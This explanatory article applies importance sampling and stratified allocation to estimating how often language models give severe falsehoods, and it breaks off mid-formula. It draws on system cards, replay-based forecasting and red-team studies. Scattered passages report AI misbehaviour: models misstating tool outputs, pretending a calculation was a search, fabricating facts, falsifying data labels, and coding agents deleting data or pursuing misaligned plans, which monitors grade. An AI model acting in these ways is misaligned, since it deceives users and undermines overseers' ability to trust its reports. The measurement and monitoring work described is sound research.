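# Importance sampling and targeted oversampling for estimating rare, severe falsehoods from AI systems

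## Why do random samples and hard test sets both fail to give the rate of severe falsehoods?

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a population average from a deliberately unrepresentative sample. The statistician samples more often where the interesting cases probably lie, records how much more often, and uses that record to correct the estimate for it. Pollsters do something similar, which they call oversampling, when they interview extra members of a small minority and then scale those answers back to the minority's true share of the electorate.

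The method is well suited to auditing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can answer thousands of medical questions acceptably and then tell one person to take a dangerous dose. Neither a random sample of answers nor a test built from questions that models have previously got wrong will show an auditor how often this happens. A random sample small enough to check contains hardly any dangerous errors. A hard test contains many, but their proportion depends on which questions were chosen for the test.

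### What the rate measures

A falsehood rate always belongs to some *query population*: a set of queries, together with how often people ask each one. The probability of each query x in that population, written p(x), is the *target distribution*. Let θ(x) be the probability that the model answers query x with a *severe falsehood*, meaning a false statement that the audit's written scale places in its most harmful class. The falsehood rate is then

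R = Σ p(x) θ(x),

with the sum running over all queries. The same model has one R on a homework site and another on a hospital help line, because p differs between them.

Evaluators need to write down the severity scale before they check any answers, because "false" covers both a wrong middle initial and a wrong dose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a monitor that uses a similar scale to grade misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and level 4 covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan. A scale for falsehoods would instead grade the harm to whoever relies on the answer.

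An auditor can also combine all the classes into one *severity-weighted rate*. Each class s gets a number of harm points c(s), and the rate is Σ p(x) Σ c(s) θ(s, x), where θ(s, x) is the chance that query x produces a falsehood of class s. Combining the classes does not make the rare one easier to measure. Suppose that 1 answer in 50 contains a trivial error worth 1 point and 1 in 4,000 contains a severe falsehood worth 1,000 points. Per answer, the trivial errors contribute 0.02 points and the severe ones 0.25, so more than nine-tenths of the total comes from the errors the auditor sees least often.

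Chance affects both which query arrives from p and how the model answers it, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. The same question can therefore get a correct answer one time and a false one the next. Suppose two models both have a rate of 1 in 4,000. The first always fails on a particular 1 in 4,000 of the queries and never on the rest, while the second has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on any query. A random sample with one answer per query cannot distinguish them. Asking every query a second time adds nothing for the first model, but for the second it is as useful as asking a new query. Auditors rarely know in advance which of the two a real model resembles, so the safe default is to ask many queries and collect one answer to each.

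In a hypothetical example, the *two-group audit*, a rule flags 2% of queries as risky, and 1% of the answers to those queries are severe falsehoods. Among answers to the other 98%, 1 in 20,000 is a severe falsehood. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00005 = 0.000249, or about 1 in 4,000. The auditor can see which queries are flagged but knows none of the error rates, and can check at most 10,000 answers.

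### The price of a random sample

Draw n answers at random and let k be the number of severe falsehoods among them. The natural estimate of R is k/n. If the checks are independent trials with probability R, then k has variance nR(1 − R), and the standard deviation of k/n is √(R(1 − R)/n). Dividing by R gives the *relative standard error*, the typical sampling error as a fraction of the quantity that the auditor wants to estimate:

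√((1 − R)/(nR)) ≈ 1/√(nR) ≈ 1/√k.

The first approximation drops the factor 1 − R, which is almost exactly 1 for a rare event. The second replaces the expected number of finds with the actual number. The relative error then depends only on the number of finds. Ten finds give a relative error of about 32% and a hundred give 10%, whether they came from a thousand checked answers or a billion. Halving the error takes four times as many finds.

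If 1 in 4,000 answers contains a severe falsehood, finding a hundred of them in a random sample requires checking about 400,000 answers, forty times as many as the auditor's budget allows. If the rate is 1 in a million, it requires checking about 100 million.

With 10,000 checks, the auditor can expect to find about 2.5 severe falsehoods, with a relative standard error of 63%. An auditor who finds five will report a rate of 1 in 2,000, and one who finds only one will report 1 in 10,000. About one audit in twelve will find none.

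The same pattern appears in real counts. For the Astra card, OpenAI had the new model redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks and got 34 flags at level 3 or above, against 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The relative errors are 17% and 12%. The gap of 39 flags is nearly four times its own sampling error (roughly √(34 + 73), or 10), so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. The rate itself is less certain. OpenAI gives 0.063%, but on sampling error alone 0.045% or 0.08% would fit nearly as well. This uncertainty remains after more than fifty thousand tasks, even though the flagged event is two and a half times as common as the severe falsehoods in the two-group audit.

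Finding no errors is also informative, though less than people tend to assume. If the true rate is R, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − R)ⁿ, or about e^(−nR). That chance falls to 5% when nR is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So an auditor who finds no errors in n checks can put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

In the two-group audit, 10,000 clean answers, meaning answers with no severe falsehoods, would put the rate below 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. The true rate of 1 in 4,000 is below that limit, so an auditor who found nothing has no grounds for calling the model safe. The same arithmetic applies to the zeros in the Astra card. None of the 54,218 tasks drew a level-4 flag, which still allows a rate of up to 1 in 18,000. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, saw no falsified data labels in 20,000 runs where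 the prompt explained what harm bad data would do, which allows a rate of up to 1 in 6,700. Showing that a rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million clean checks. Even then, the limit holds only if the answers are drawn at random from the population in question and the *judge*, the person or model that labels each answer as a severe falsehood or not, misses no severe falsehoods.

### Uniform replay of real conversations

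Large random samples become practical when machines both produce and grade the answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They start from recent conversations between users and a model already in service. They pick user messages uniformly at random, discard everything after each chosen message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They then audit the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and write a fixed set of grading instructions for each kind they want to track. A language model grader labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that behaviour will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

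The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excluded enterprise accounts, outside software that calls the models directly, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The estimate therefore doesn't cover, for instance, falsehoods about an uploaded contract.

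The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved their replay system and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts, which are the ones that count, were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not wholly in advance.

The forecasts were fairly accurate. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome from three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the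 outcome was 35.2. In 11 of the 20 categories, replay scored better than simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2, but it was no better on average. Its advantage was in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it came closer in 8 of them.

The category nearest to a falsehood rate is "fabricated facts", and here the result was poor. Williams and colleagues forecast 127.2 cases per 100,000 replies. The realised rate was 322.3, two and a half times as high. GPT-5.2 had stood at 267.7, so simply carrying the old number forward would have come much closer, and in no other category did replay lose so much ground to that baseline. (The registered version of the GPT-5.2 figure was 74, a transcription error that flattered the forecast; the team found and corrected it.)

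Sampling error cannot account for a miss of this size. A rate of 127.2 per 100,000 in roughly 200,000 replayed conversations means about 250 cases, which gives a relative standard error of about 6% (1/√250). The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, and much less to changes in what users were asking. A sample ten times the size would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. The same system, on the same traffic, came very close for "lying about tools", where the model misstates or invents the output of a tool. The forecast was 198.2 and the outcome was 206.8, while the old rate was 65.0.

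"Fabricated facts" are also not the same as severe falsehoods. The grader counts a reply only when the model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise. It misses falsehoods that the model's reasoning treats as true, which may well be more common. The category has no severity classes, so an invented film credit and an invented drug interaction each count once.

Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be and still be detected in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds with a total error probability of 5%. The threshold came to 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the expected number of occurrences is twenty, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is about 1 in 200. OpenAI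 gives a lower limit, 1 in 200,000 messages, for measuring a behaviour that is already on the list.

Uniform sampling cannot reliably measure rates below these floors. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing even once in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the resulting bias, but they leave this to future versions. They also point out that no such scheme would catch failures that come from a model's new abilities and never appear when old conversations are replayed.

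Falsehoods are also harder to grade than fabricated facts in this study's sense, which a grader can find by reading the model's reasoning. To establish that a statement about a drug or a statute is false, and how much harm it could do, a grader has to check it against outside evidence. If that takes a doctor or a lawyer, a budget of 10,000 answers is already generous.

### Test sets made of failures

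For factuality, OpenAI's system cards take the opposite approach. The test in the Astra card uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any factual error in these cases and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against reading these error rates as production rates, which it expects to be far lower because it chose especially error-prone cases.

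An earlier card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers that model's August update and has three such sets: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations in which users flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looks for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets, and OpenAI gives the same warning.

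The warning is correct, and no later calculation can remove the need for it. Converting a test set's error rate into a rate for the query population requires knowing each query's *inclusion probability*, its chance of entering the set. Nobody knows that chance for a flagged conversation, because it depends on a user noticing the error and choosing to report it. The most harmful falsehoods may be the ones that users believed and therefore did not report. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

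A hard test can misstate the true rate and also fail to track changes in it. In the two-group audit, a test made only of flagged queries has an error rate of 1%, forty times the overall rate. Suppose a new model lowers the test's error rate to 0.4%, a 60% improvement. If the rate among unflagged queries stays at 1 in 20,000, the overall rate falls by 48%. If the unflagged rate rises to 1 in 4,000, the test result is still 0.4%, but the overall rate rises by 30%, to 0.0325%.

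Something like this seems to happen in practice. Williams and colleagues compared their uniform replay with the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which are real prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. They checked whether each method had correctly predicted if a rate would rise or fall with the next release. Nine categories and three releases gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

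| | Uniform replay | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate moved by at least 1.5 times (13 cases) | 12 correct (92%) | 7 correct (54%) |
| All cases (27) | 20 correct (74%) | 16 correct (59%) |

On the larger changes, then, the hard prompts predicted the direction about as well as a coin toss. Three of their six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on the hard prompts. The prompts therefore gave no direction, which the researchers scored as wrong. Without those three, replay scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts 7 of 10, a much less striking difference. Two more misses concern help with violent wrongdoing, which both times became rarer in real use while the failure rate on the hard prompts rose. The two-group arithmetic allows this divergence. The last miss is a rise in sexual content under GPT-5.2, which replay also got wrong.

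The comparison includes only thirteen cases, all about disallowed content such as hate, harassment and self-harm, because hard prompts existed only for those categories. None concerns falsehoods, so the comparison applies to factuality by analogy at best, and the forecast for fabricated facts is a reason not to rely too heavily on that analogy. The arithmetic still applies, because a test that covers only the risky queries misses any kind of fault in the rest.

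OpenAI used both approaches in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, testing factuality on user-flagged conversations and separately forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT by replay. In the forecast, OpenAI calls the overall rate of fabricated facts very low, but says the judge for this category has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. OpenAI continued to use the user-flagged test through October 2026, in both *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

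An auditor of severe falsehoods needs a sample that is as rich in errors as a hard test set, but with inclusion probabilities that the auditor sets instead of ones that depend on who happened to complain. The two-group audit can provide such a sample. A random sample of 10,000 answers includes about 200 from flagged queries, and those yield two severe falsehoods. If the auditor gives the flagged queries half of the budget, they yield about fifty. Flagged queries then make up half of the sample but only 2% of the population, so each error among them has to count for much less than an error elsewhere. The auditor knows exactly how much less and corrects for it with a factor called the *importance weight*.

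## How does reweighting turn a skewed sample into an unbiased estimate?

Suppose users ask query x with probability p(x), but the auditor draws it with probability q(x), where q is called the *proposal distribution*. If q(x) is ten times p(x), the query appears in the sample ten times too often, so each error on it should count as a tenth of an error. This correction factor, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), is called the importance weight.

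Let fᵢ be 1 if the judge labels answer i a severe falsehood and 0 if not. With n checked answers, the estimate of the falsehood rate is the weighted mean

R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) fᵢ.

Query x draws a severe falsehood with probability θ(x), so the expected value of a single term is

E[w f] = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · θ(x) = Σ p(x) θ(x) = R.

The q in the weight cancels the probability q of the draw. The mean of n such terms has the same expected value, which completes the proof. Owen's lectures, *Monte Carlo* (2018), give the general version. If q is a bad guess at where the errors are, the estimate varies more from sample to sample, but its average over repeated samples is still R.

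### The two-group audit with weights

The auditor in the two-group audit gives each group half of the 10,000 checks.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the query population | 2% | 98% |
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 | 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 |
| Answers checked | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe falsehoods expected | 50 | 0.25 |
| Expected contribution to the estimate | 0.02% | 0.0049% |

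The contributions add up to 0.0249%, the true rate. Without weights, the auditor would report about 50 errors in 10,000 answers, or 0.5%, about twenty times the true rate.

The number of errors found in an actual audit is always whole, though. The most likely outcome is about 50 errors among the flagged answers and none among the others, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.04/10,000 = 0.02%. A single unflagged error adds 1.96/10,000, or 0.0196 percentage points, which is as much as 49 flagged errors add. It would raise the estimate to 0.0396%.

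About 78% of such audits find no unflagged error, and about 19% find exactly one. With fifty flagged errors, the estimate is a fifth too low in the first case and nearly 60% too high in the second. It is still unbiased, because the rarer overestimates exactly balance the common underestimates. The spread of the estimates depends on how the auditor divides the budget.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, uses the same kind of weights. It covers two sites. One of them, skills.rest, has 64.4% of the packages but only half of the sample, so its packages get a weight of 0.644/0.50 = 1.29, and those from the other site get 0.71. The study also oversampled packages that contain scripts, raising their share from 11.5% of the population to 40% of the sample. When an auditor skews a sample in two ways, the safe weight is the population share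 of each combination of features divided by its sample share. Multiplying two separate weights gives the same answer only if the two features are unrelated in both the population and the sample.

### Two formulas from survey sampling

Survey statisticians use the same correction for finite populations, such as all the firms in a city. A log of N queries is also a finite population. Let yᵢ be 1 if the answer to query i is a severe falsehood and 0 otherwise.

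Hansen and Hurwitz's formula, from *On the Theory of Sampling from Finite Populations* (1943), applies when the auditor samples with replacement, so that the same entry can come up twice. If each draw picks entry i with probability qᵢ, the estimated rate is

R̂ = (1/N) · (1/n) Σ yᵢ/qᵢ.

Each entry is 1/N of the log, so 1/(N qᵢ) is its importance weight, and the formula is the weighted mean in different notation.

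Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a formula that works with or without replacement. It uses each entry's inclusion probability πᵢ for the sample as a whole, not its chance on a single draw, and counts each sampled entry once:

R̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ.

Entry i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds yᵢ, and the estimate is unbiased.

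Suppose the log in the two-group audit holds 10 million queries, of which 200,000 are flagged, and the auditor picks 5,000 different queries from each group. A flagged query then has a 1 in 40 chance of selection and an unflagged one a 1 in 1,960 chance, so each flagged error stands for 40 errors in the log and each unflagged error for 1,960. If the auditor finds 50 flagged errors and no unflagged ones, the estimate is 2,000 errors in 10 million queries, which is 0.02% again. One additional unflagged error would raise the estimate to 3,960 errors, or 0.0396%.

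Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a lesson from an online statistics course, applies both formulas to three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A surveyor makes two draws with replacement, picking the farms with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Over all possible samples, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimates of the total range from 30 to 50 and the Horvitz–Thompson estimates from 16.7 to 54.9. Both average exactly 42, though no single sample gives 42. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates vary more here because that formula counts a farm only once even if the surveyor draws it twice. Such repeats are rare in a modest sample from a log of millions of queries.

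For the same reason, the choice of formula often matters little in practice. Penn State notes that sampling with and without replacement give similar results when the sample is a small part of the population, and that statisticians often use the simpler with-replacement formulas as an approximation. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a Pinterest paper, samples items without replacement to measure how often users see various kinds of content, then applies the with-replacement Hansen–Hurwitz formula.

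### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Sometimes an auditor knows the weights only up to a constant factor. A company might disclose that users ask one kind of question fifty times as often as another, without saying what share of all traffic either kind makes up. The unknown constant cancels if the auditor divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

R̃ = Σ wᵢ fᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Statisticians call this *self-normalised* importance sampling. As Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues note in *BR-SNIS* (2022), it can reduce the scatter of the estimates but introduces a bias, since the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, prove that under mild conditions the bias for large n is close to

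−(1/n) · E[w² (f − R)],

where the expectation is over draws from q. The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n.

In the two-group audit, if the auditor tosses a coin before each of the 10,000 draws to decide which group to sample, the formula gives an upward bias of only about 0.015% of the rate. If the auditor instead takes exactly 5,000 from each group, the weights add up to 5,000 × 0.04 + 5,000 × 1.96 = 10,000, which is n, so the two estimates are identical and there is no bias.

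Self-normalising does much more harm when the sample leaves out part of the population. Suppose the auditor spends all 10,000 checks on flagged queries, each with a weight of 0.02, and finds 100 errors. The plain estimate is 100 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.02%, which accounts correctly for the flagged errors but omits the unflagged ones. In the self-normalised estimate, the weights cancel, leaving 100/10,000, or 1%, which is forty times the true rate. Owen therefore sets a stricter condition for the self-normalised estimate. The proposal must cover every query users ask, including those that never go wrong, because the sum of the weights has to represent the whole population.

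### What the auditor has to know

The plain estimate is unbiased as long as every query that can produce an error has a positive chance of selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which uses importance sampling to measure very rare language-model errors, states the condition this way. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which queries can produce errors, so it is safer to give every query in the population some chance. The estimate omits errors on queries that can't be selected, and its apparent precision doesn't reflect the omission.

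The auditor must also know what that chance was. Researchers often try to estimate it afterwards, and *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an idea of how well that works. The paper examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. It directly measures the bias from scoring only the problems the model answered correctly, by comparing them with the full set. The model passed the test 50.7% of the time over the full set and about 7 percentage points more often on the problems it answered correctly.

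The researchers then estimated each problem's chance of selection from its number of reasoning steps and reweighted the sample. This lowered the figure to 56.4%, removing only 23% of the gap. A more flexible model of the selection chance removed 34%. Nothing looked wrong with the weights, which had a mean of 1.95 and a maximum of 3.83. Presumably the number of steps explained little of the relationship between selection and passing the test. An auditor without the full set for comparison could not have detected the remaining error.

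Mistakes about the target distribution bias the estimate. If flagged queries are 4% of traffic instead of 2%, their weight should be 0.08, and the same fifty errors give an estimate of 0.04%, twice as high.

Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. A false alarm on an unflagged query adds the same 0.0196 points to the estimated rate as a real error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), also from Pinterest, shows that for rare content, a judge's false alarms distort the rate far more than its misses do.

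### Prompts that have no weights

Many of the worst known failures of language models come from red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, but their prompts can't be reweighted to estimate the failure rate in the population. Each prompt would need the weight p(x)/q(x), and neither probability is available for a prompt that someone invented. The exact prompt may never have appeared in real traffic, so the log can't be used to estimate p(x). The other probability, q(x), is the chance that this person would think of this exact wording, which no one can estimate.

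A prompt that a user volunteers comes from real traffic, so an auditor might work out p(x), but q(x) is unknown, as it is for OpenAI's user-flagged conversations. Even a known reporting rate would not be enough. If users report 1 in 50 of the errors they notice, multiplying the reports by 50 estimates how many errors they noticed. No multiplier can account for the errors they believed, because those have an inclusion probability of zero.

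*Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) contrasts probability sampling, which lets a researcher estimate the margin of error from the results, with judgment sampling and convenience sampling. Red-team prompts are a judgment sample because an expert picks them, and volunteered prompts are a convenience sample.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the success rates red-teamers report depend on the model, but also on how the testers elicit the harm, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that for similar reasons, many published comparisons of such rates do not compare like with like.

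Red-team results are still good evidence of whether the model can produce a given harmful output at all. Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure has a false-positive probability of ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, or 20 when ε = 0.05. For a rare enough failure, a test of any practical size that finds no failures barely changes those odds. Red-team results don't give a failure rate, but the prompts that produced failures can help an auditor recognise which real queries are risky.

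### Scoring and sampling a log

An auditor can get usable weights by using a random number generator to select from recorded queries. A program first gives every query in the log a *risk score* m(x), which predicts how likely the query is to lead to a severe falsehood. The auditor turns the scores into selection probabilities, saves them, and draws the sample. The model then answers the selected queries, and the judge checks the answers. Scoring a query has to take much less work than checking an answer, because the program scores the whole log and the judge checks only the sample.

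If the auditor draws queries in proportion to p(x) m(x), the weight takes a simple form:

w(x) = m̄/m(x),

where m̄ is the average score over the query population. A query with ten times the average score counts for a tenth. The equal split in the two-group audit amounts to scoring unflagged queries 1 and flagged queries 49. The average score is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 49 = 1.96, and the weights come out as 1.96 and 0.04, as before. Pinterest's sampling in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* follows this pattern, with the number of times users saw an item in place of p and a machine-learning model's score as m.

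An inaccurate score doesn't bias the estimate. If the score rates a dangerous query as fairly safe, the auditor draws that query less often but gives it a larger weight, and the two effects cancel on average. But the auditor needs to keep every score above zero and finalize the scores before seeing any labels. If the auditor later drops a sampled query because it looks dull, or adds one because it looks alarming, the saved probabilities no longer match how the sample was chosen.

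### A public log in place of a private one

The best log belongs to the company that runs the model, and outsiders rarely get access to it. OpenAI tested a public substitute, WildChat, which Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their chats without identifying details. There was good reason to expect a poor match with company logs, because people who share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and habits have changed since 2024. About two-thirds of the conversations in the test had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a lone greeting.

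Williams and colleagues repeated their replay test on 100,000 random WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Estimates of misbehaviour rates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. WildChat-based predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

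A factor of 2.44 is respectable for conversations that old, but it is large compared with the sampling error that an auditor works to reduce. If the true rate is 1 in 4,000, an estimate off by that factor would be about 1 in 1,600 or 1 in 9,800. The factor is also an average. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider test on five models, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about eleven of the real rate.

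The outlook may be worse for falsehoods. Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories, including fabricated facts, as most relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in many steps. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the remaining categories, but don't give a separate figure for fabricated facts. The 37 calls for some caution, because they also put the mean error over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, at 3.6 times. The larger figure must come from a different kind of average, probably one dominated by a few extreme misses.

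Importance weights could correct part of the mismatch between the public log and current traffic. If medical questions made up 2% of the log and 6% of current traffic, an auditor could give each medical question in the log a weight of 3. A company could make this possible by publishing each topic's share of its traffic, without releasing any conversations. The correction would still miss differences within a topic, such as longer conversations or sicker patients. It also can't account for kinds of conversations that are missing from the log. Chats from 2023 include essentially none in which the model searches a patient's records and then recommends a dose, so an auditor would have no such conversations to reweight.

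## How much work can oversampling save, and which sampling scheme is best?

As long as the proposal distribution gives every possible error some chance of being sampled, the choice of proposal affects only how much the estimates vary, and therefore how many answers an auditor has to check to reach a given precision. A good proposal can save most of the checking that a plain random sample would require, but a bad one requires more checking than a random sample.

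### The variance of a weighted estimate

Each checked answer contributes a term w(x)f, whose mean is R. The variance of a term is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Because f is either 0 or 1, f² = f, and the mean of the square is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² · θ(x) = Σ p(x)² θ(x)/q(x).

Averaging n independent terms divides the variance by n:

Var(R̂) = (1/n) [Σ p(x)² θ(x)/q(x) − R²].

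In a random sample q equals p, so the sum is R and the formula reduces to R(1 − R)/n, as before. When errors are rare, R² is tiny and the variance depends almost entirely on the sum, which becomes large if the auditor seldom draws queries that produce a substantial share of the errors.

In the two-group audit, let a be the share of checks that go to flagged queries. The sum is then

0.02² × 0.01/a + 0.98² × 0.00005/(1 − a) = 0.000004/a + 0.000048/(1 − a).

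The unflagged numerator is twelve times the flagged one, even though unflagged queries produce only a fifth of the severe falsehoods. An even split (a = 0.5) gives a sum of 0.000104, compared with 0.000249 for a random sample. This divides the variance by about 2.4, so 10,000 weighted checks give the same precision as about 24,000 random ones. Fixing the number of checks in each group beforehand, instead of leaving it to chance, changes these figures by well under 1%.

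### Why the best proposal uses a square root

Suppose that each query either always or never produces a severe falsehood, and that the auditor knows which. The auditor can then sample only the failing queries, in proportion to p. Every sampled query is a failure with weight R, so a single check gives the exact estimate. But as Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling*, the constant needed to normalize these sampling probabilities is R itself, the quantity the auditor wants to estimate.

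Real auditors have at best a probability that each query will fail, and using these probabilities the same way saves nothing over a random sample. A query with a 1% chance of failing would be sampled 200 times as often as an equally common query with a 1 in 20,000 chance. But with q = pθ/R, the sum in the variance formula becomes R Σ p(x) = R, the same as in a random sample.

What matters is how much an outcome varies, and a yes-or-no outcome with a small probability θ has a standard deviation of about √θ. Two hundred times the risk means only about fourteen times the scatter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this exact:

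(Σ p²θ/q)(Σ q) ≥ (Σ p√θ)².

The two sides are equal only when q is proportional to p√θ. Since Σ q = 1, the lowest possible variance is [(Σ p√θ)² − R²]/n. If q is proportional to pθᵇ, the sum equals (Σ pθᵇ)(Σ pθ¹⁻ᵇ), which stays the same when b and 1 − b are swapped. Random sampling (b = 0) therefore has the same variance as sampling in proportion to risk (b = 1), and the best value is halfway between them, at b = 1/2, which gives the square root.

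The possible saving depends on how unevenly the risk is spread over queries. The two models both fail once in 4,000 answers, but oversampling saves nothing for the one with the same small chance of failing on every query, because √θ is the same everywhere. For the model that always fails on particular queries, the saving is unlimited, but only if the auditor can find those queries.

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the corresponding rule for the self-normalised estimate. For a yes-or-no error, q should be proportional to p√((1 − 2R)θ + R²). This is almost p√θ when errors are rare, but it still gives each query that never fails a small probability, because these queries help determine the sum of the weights. Owen notes that even with perfect knowledge of which queries always fail, the best self-normalised scheme takes half of its draws from the others.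 With 10,000 checks, its relative standard error is still about 2%, whereas the plain estimate would be exact.

### How to divide the checks between groups

Jerzy Neyman published the group version of this rule for surveys in 1934. Under *Neyman allocation*, the number of checks in a group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. That product is 0.02 × √0.01 = 0.002 for the flagged queries and 0.98 × √0.00005 = 0.0069 for the unflagged ones, so the flagged group gets 0.002/0.0089, or about 22% of the checks. This cuts the variance by a factor of about 3.1.

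| Share of checks on flagged queries | Severe falsehoods expected | Equivalent random checks | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (random sample) | 2.5 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 22% (Neyman allocation) | 23 | 31,000 | 36% |
| 50% (even split) | 50 | 24,000 | 41% |
| 80% (in proportion to risk) | 80 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 99% | 99 | 500 | 278% |

The number of falsehoods found keeps rising down the table, but the precision of the estimated rate peaks early and then falls sharply. With random sampling, the relative error depended only on how many falsehoods were found, but with weighted sampling it also depends on where they come from. An auditor who tries to catch as many falsehoods as possible will estimate their rate imprecisely.

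Even the best split leaves an error of 36%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 129,000 checks, which is fewer than the 400,000 a random sample would need but still thirteen times the budget.

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find, but rough guesses work nearly as well. An auditor whose guess for the unflagged group's error rate is a quarter of the true value will give the flagged group 37% of the checks and still gain a factor of 2.9. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada survey-methods paper, proves a similar result for compromises between Neyman allocation and sampling in proportion to group size: allocations close to the best compromise perform nearly as well as it does. The auditor can also update the guesses using the first labels, as the algorithm in *TS-Neyman* (2026) does.

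The gains are much smaller when errors are common. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) tests the rule on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using a small model to predict where a larger one is uncertain. With five groups, the squared error of the estimate is about 84% of that from uniform sampling, compared with about 91% when each group contributes equal numbers. Allocation based on the true standard deviations does hardly any better, so better predictions would barely help. The groups are probably too similar. Two equal-sized groups with error rates of 40% and 10% have standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.30, which would give almost the same saving, 17%. The saving can be larger for severe falsehoods, because their rates can differ between groups by a factor of hundreds.

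Neyman allocation is also the best rule only when the goal is to estimate a rate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers an evaluator who collects labels until there is enough evidence to decide on an update. The best design is different in that case, because Neyman allocation can assign too few labels to the prompts that limit how fast evidence accumulates.

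### Severity scores and unequal costs

If the audit estimates a severity-weighted rate, the expected square of an answer's harm points takes the place of θ. *Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation* (2021), a paper on earthquake damage, gives the general form of the variance, with a squared loss averaged over the possible outcomes. For harm points c(s), the best proposal is

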